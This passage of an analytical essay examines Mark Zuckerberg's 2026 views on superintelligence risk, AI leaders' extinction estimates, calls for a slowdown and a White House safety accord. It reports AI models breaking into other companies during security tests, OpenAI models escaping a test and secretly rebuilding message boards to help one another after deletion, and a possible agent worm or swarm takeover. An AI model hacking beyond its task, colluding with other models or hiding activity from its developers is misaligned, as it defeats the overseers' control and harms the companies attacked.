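The hundredfold figure also undercuts what he told Patel in 2024, that scarce chips and slow power-plant construction made a runaway unlikely. Those limits restrict the number of gigawatts, but software could still get more intelligence from each one. Epoch estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that pace, a hundredfold increase would take a little over four years of construction, whereas Zuckerberg now imagines an AI achieving the equivalent without a new power station. The essay *Foom & Doom 1* describes the classic runaway scenario, associated with Yudkowsky,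 as needing so little compute that a small team could do it with a "brain in a box in a basement". Zuckerberg's version needs much more, about half of Colossus 1, one of Musk's data centres in Memphis, but many companies and governments could afford that.

He also writes that any AI engaged in recursive self-improvement is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals". That isn't true by definition, since engineers could set the goal and examine each change. But if he believes it, he is proposing that Meta run a system that no person directs and rely on everyone else's agents to contain it. He says it is "not clear that there is any way to expect benevolence" from such a system, so he shares the pessimists' doubts about its benevolence but thinks a balance of power can contain it. He wants laboratories to monitor its objectives and to "coordinate and adjust appropriately" at any sign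 of harmful behaviour.

### The Muse Spark break-in

On 5 August, five days before the essay appeared, Meta said that its model Muse Spark had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Meta blamed a "misconfiguration by Irregular", an outside testing company, which had accidentally given the model internet access, according to a CNN report quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026). The model then exploited a security vulnerability in the other company's systems. Meta promised a full retrospective (Osmonbekov, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

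Zuckerberg did not mention this in the essay. When he cited the security incident at Hugging Face, he also left out that the intruders were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test.

Muse Spark was taking a hacking test in an environment that someone had failed to close off, and no one has shown that it was trying to take over anything. The incident is weak evidence of what a superintelligence would want, but it does bear on whether developers can contain the systems they have now. Katie Moussouris, whose firm Luta Security helps companies manage software vulnerabilities, told Osmonbekov that she was "taken aback" by how long the three companies had needed to detect such behaviour. In Chan and Ortutay (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked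 more broadly what made Meta think that "they — or anyone —" could control something exponentially smarter. He wants governments to pause advanced AI development.

The break-ins matter for the balance of power too, because agents can check one another only if they don't all fail at once. According to a report quoted by Willison (2026), Google had confirmed by October that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test run by Irregular, a contractor also involved in the similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The four laboratories are rivals that trained their models separately, yet sharing a contractor was enough to connect their failures. Personal agents would have much more in common. Millions of people may use copies of the same model with the same weaknesses, so a trick that fools one copy will probably fool the rest.

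Competing agents might also cooperate. OpenAI's researchers found that, before the Hugging Face breach, its models had used an internal message board to help one another without the company's knowledge. The models rebuilt such boards after OpenAI deleted the first ones, Platformer reported. Those agents belonged to one company and had no rival owners to serve, so they are an imperfect model for Zuckerberg's world. But the cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison also quoted, thought little separated the two cases. He wrote that replacing the test machines with personal agents like Muse that read email and shared documents would provide "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs", a worm being a program that copies itself from one computer to the next.

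Different developers, different training methods and limits on what agents can send one another would all reduce this danger. Giving a billion people the same agent would not, but having several laboratories with different values, as Zuckerberg has called for, would help.

### Who would hold the balance?

Most people would not own the computers that run their agents. According to Epoch AI, Meta owned roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and together with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle it owned 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. In Shimabukuro's (2026) summary, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, agreed with Zuckerberg's goal but pointed out that a balance of power among a system's users is not a balance of power over the system itself. If every agent runs on Meta's machines under Meta's licences, Meta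 can change them all. The private mode that Zuckerberg promises would stop the company from reading a user's information but would not give the user control of the model.

Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open-source AI, which people need to defend voting systems and other infrastructure against hackers. But he said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems Meta had designed, even fully open ones. Mike Masnick was harsher in Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026). He agreed that concentration is dangerous, but recalled that Facebook had taken legal action against a company that tried to build on top of its service. He suggested that Zuckerberg discovered the dangers of concentration around the time Meta lost its lead. That is a good reason to distrust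 Meta as the distributor, but Zuckerberg's self-interest doesn't make him wrong about monopolies.

Yank-Jacobs thinks Meta's success has made its position more dangerous. Its views on safety mattered less while its models lagged, but Muse Wonder is now among the most capable models. If Meta puts speed ahead of safeguards, it can force more careful companies to choose between their precautions and their customers. Musk described much the same competitive pressure to the governors in 2017, and Zuckerberg's confidence in each laboratory's own incentives does not address it.

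Zuckerberg's best reply is that the critics' alternatives also require trust. A laboratory with the only superintelligence would have to get alignment right the first time, and if it did, its owners would hold power that nobody could take away. A worldwide pause would need governments strong enough to enforce it. If one system goes wrong, people are probably better off having other powerful systems to fight it. This is a serious argument for having several independent developers and letting outsiders inspect their work, but it doesn't show that everyone needs a superintelligence or that giving everyone one would be enough to keep humans in control.

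Zuckerberg accepts that he shouldn't decide alone. Under a new arrangement, Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them, and he urged other companies to do the same. The arrangement is worth having because directors who have put criteria on record will find it harder to overlook a breach. But he did not say they could block a release, and he can replace them because he controls a majority of Meta's votes. Their new power also doesn't cover what a model does before release, although Muse Spark broke into another company during a test, and a self-improving system could do all of its work inside a data centre without being released.

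## How does his position compare with other AI leaders' risk estimates?

Zuckerberg appears never to have put a number on the risk. He gave none to Döpfner, Fridman or Patel, or in the August essay, and his remarks are too vague to infer one. In 2024 he thought a runaway was not particularly likely, which could mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand. He told Axios that centralisation worried him more than other dangers, but did not say how likely any of them was.

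Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, won't give a number either. When a reporter on Capitol Hill asked him on 30 July 2026 for the percentage chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he said the odds were "very low" but refused to give even a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). He said anyone willing to name an exact figure must be better than he was at statistics or at predicting the future.

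Other AI leaders have been more willing to estimate the risk. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Axios in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". A year later, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) put Amodei's range at 10 to 25 per cent. Musk told China Media Group in September 2026 that he saw about a 90 per cent chance of a good scenario for AI and a 10 per cent chance of a bad one, according to Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026). *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects recent statements by LeCun, who has left Meta and founded AMI Labs, and by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks. The two older statements below are from Hassabis, who spoke about the risk in a 2024 podcast interview, and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field,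 who gave a figure to the Australian broadcaster ABC in 2023.

| Person | Statement | Event meant | Time horizon | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 25%; range of 10–25% reported in 2026 | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported | September 2025 | Axios; Shontell |
| Elon Musk | About 10% | A bad scenario for AI | None reported | September 2026 | Life.ru |
| Sam Altman | "Very low", no figure | AI wipes out humanity | None reported | July 2026 | TMZ |
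| Demis Hassabis | Above zero, worth careful research | "Doom", undefined | None reported | February 2024 | Podcast interview |
| Yann LeCun | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom", undefined | None reported | Reported September 2026 | Scribner |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | "Doom", undefined | None reported | August 2026 | Scribner |
| Yoshua Bengio | About 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic", including through human misuse | Unclear; assumed even odds of human-level AI within a decade | July 2023 | ABC (Australia) |

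### Why the figures cannot be ranked

Amodei's 25 per cent is compatible with Altman's "very low" because the two men were answering different questions. The reporter asked Altman about everyone dying. Amodei was estimating the chance of things going "really, really badly", which could also cover a permanent dictatorship or a world run by AI without human input.

In April 2023, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave separate estimates for two outcomes. He put about 20 per cent on powerful AI wiping out all or most of humanity, and about 50 per cent on humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building such AI. Readers who saw the two figures reported separately could mistake them for a change of mind.

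Musk's figures vary in a similar way. In July he accepted a 20 per cent chance of annihilation, according to IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026). In September Senator Ted Cruz said Musk had told him the chance of AI destroying humanity was 10 to 20 per cent, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). Later that month Musk gave a 10 per cent chance of a bad scenario, which should be at least as likely as annihilation because annihilation is one such scenario. He may have become more hopeful, or he may just be using round numbers loosely.

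Time horizons matter as much. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10 per cent "within the next decade". A constant risk of 10 per cent per decade would add up to just over half by 2100. The risk probably wouldn't stay constant, since much of the danger may come in the few years around the arrival of superintelligence, but a figure without a date could refer to the next decade or the whole century. People also get the dates wrong. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quoted Hubinger correctly and then restated his claim as extinction "by 2030".

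Some estimates depend on how carefully people build AI. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would mean "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover". *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that he separately put the chance that misalignment would stop people from living normally within a year at perhaps 20 per cent, counting collateral damage as well as death and enslavement. Most of the figures in the table come without such conditions. Amodei's 25 per cent doesn't show whether he is already counting on safety work to reduce the risk.

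Hinton said in a 2024 interview that his own impression of the risk was above 50 per cent, but that he lowered his estimate to between 10 and 20 per cent after considering what other experts thought. In August 2026 he told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

### Do guesses like these matter?

Shendruk would go further than Hinton and reject the estimates altogether. She calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" because AI has never caused an extinction, so there is no record from which to calculate the odds, as there is for plane crashes. Combining many people's estimates doesn't solve this problem. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts in AI and forecasting about threats to humanity. In nearly every group, estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from zero to about 75 per cent. The highest group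 median was 4.75 per cent.

This is a good reason not to treat 10 per cent as much more precise than 5 or 20. But it doesn't support Zuckerberg's dismissals, because a risk that nobody can measure can't be shown to be negligible. Even rough estimates can differ enough to support different policies. In the earlier illustration, a year's delay was worthwhile only if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 7,500. In 2024 LeCun put the risk below 0.01 per cent, or 1 in 10,000, so on his estimate the delay would be a mistake even if it removed the danger completely. On Hubinger's 10 per cent, the delay would be worthwhile if it removed more than about 1/750 of the danger.

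Zuckerberg can't be placed on this scale without a number. His position also might not depend on a low estimate, since someone who thought the risk was high could still oppose a slowdown if they believed it would leave superintelligence in fewer hands. In a post quoted in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026), Altman named two ways for AI to go very badly: humans lose control of it, or one person, company or country uses it to gain enormous power. The second is close to Zuckerberg's own concern, yet Altman supports slowing down, even though he thinks extinction is very unlikely.

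### The 2023 statement and the 2026 call to slow down

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Hinton and Bengio all signed it, but Zuckerberg and LeCun did not. The statement committed signers to little, since it gave no probability and included no requests to companies. But signing it meant saying publicly that extinction was a serious possibility, which Zuckerberg had spent years discouraging people from saying.

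On 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that laboratories must slow the pace at which they improve their models. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* reports that Amodei called for the slowdown because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task. He worried that in six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. He promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Altman and Musk agreed within a day, and Hassabis also supported him.

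Amodei was not asking for a complete halt. At a conference three days later, he argued that even if AI stopped improving, companies were using only 5 or 10 per cent of its possible value, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. The percentages are his guess, but his argument is relevant to Zuckerberg's old complaint that slowing AI means giving up safer cars and better diagnosis. Hospitals could get many of those benefits by using existing models better.

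Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, told the same conference that companies should pause to fix a product they find unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can". He called the choice between speed and safety a false one. Zuckerberg made much the same argument in his post that day, and more directly in an interview with NBC News later in the month. *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that he told NBC he saw no need for "some kind of industrywide coordination". He said each laboratory should take whatever time it needs when it finds a problem, and that there was "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right". He added that "a lot of rhetoric" was "filled with doom".

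Zuckerberg accepts that a laboratory should sometimes stop, but rejects the idea that laboratories should agree to stop together. His approach works best when the people harmed are the company's own customers, who can leave. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face was not using them, so it could not respond by dropping them. A company that pays for only part of the damage it might do has too little reason to slow down, and even less if a rival would use the time to get ahead. Fear of losing customers also did not keep Meta out of trouble over child safety. In August, it agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of state attorneys general, according to The Express Tribune, though a settlement doesn't prove the claims.

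In November Amodei proposed replacing voluntary restraint with law. His plan would let the government block risky training and would make a laboratory wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Zuckerberg's remarks to NBC are not a rebuttal to it, because he spoke two months earlier and was discussing coordination among companies. A law that bound every American laboratory would at least remove the fear of losing ground to an American rival, though not to a Chinese one.

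### The White House accord

Three days after the reports of the NBC interview, Zuckerberg signed an industry-wide agreement that he had reportedly drafted. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a state dinner the week before for Chinese President Xi Jinping, where Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang and circulated a draft before President Trump's lunch for technology executives on 29 September, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*. Politico's sources called Zuckerberg the chief architect, though two of them said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment.

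The White House Accord on Super Intelligence asks companies that train and deploy the most advanced models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
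- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, company president Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

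The accord has no legal force, creates no new regulatory requirements, and sets no penalties or timetable. Trump called it "morally binding", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and acknowledged in the text that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Zuckerberg told reporters outside that "this is a start."

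The planned board committee closely resembles Zuckerberg's August arrangement for Meta's directors, except that it covers training as well as release. At Meta, though, the auditors would still report to directors whom Zuckerberg can replace. The accord also lets each laboratory choose its own speed, the issue on which Amodei and Zuckerberg had disagreed all month. That probably helped both of them sign. Amodei spoke quite warmly of the accord at the White House, saying "we can win safely", according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

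### Who gains from which position?

Meta has obvious reasons to oppose limits. It is spending heavily on data centres, and it became competitive again only this autumn, with Muse Wonder. A slowdown that held every laboratory to the same pace would have kept Meta behind the leaders. But a rule that held back only the strongest models would have helped it catch up, so Zuckerberg might have welcomed some versions of Amodei's idea out of self-interest alone. Huang's interest in opposing limits is simpler, since Nvidia sells the chips.

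Critics make the opposite charge against his rivals. After the 2023 statement, some newspapers suggested that its signatories wanted publicity or regulatory capture, the economists' term for rules that keep competitors out. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, used the same phrase about Amodei's November plan. Shendruk adds that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is doing now and from the people who profit from them. The suspicion is reasonable, since a leading company has less to lose from rules that keep companies in their current positions, and a start-up would find audits and evaluators much harder to afford than OpenAI would. Start-ups would have the same difficulty with Zuckerberg's accord if Congress made it law.

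Altman has given something up for his position, at least for now. He told Shontell that OpenAI's stock market listing was "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and would wait until 2027. He also said he would disappoint his investors if he had to stop development, though that promise is untested. Coxon gave up a job at one of the companies that the supposed scheme would enrich.

Hinton and Bengio have no leading laboratory to protect, and their estimates fall in the same range as Amodei's and Musk's, so commercial motives can't fully explain the high estimates. LeCun still thinks the danger is remote now that Meta no longer pays him, so his opinion doesn't depend entirely on his former employer, although he has an AI company of his own. Commercial motives matter more when a company asks for trust, as Zuckerberg does when he says that each laboratory will stop by itself when it should.
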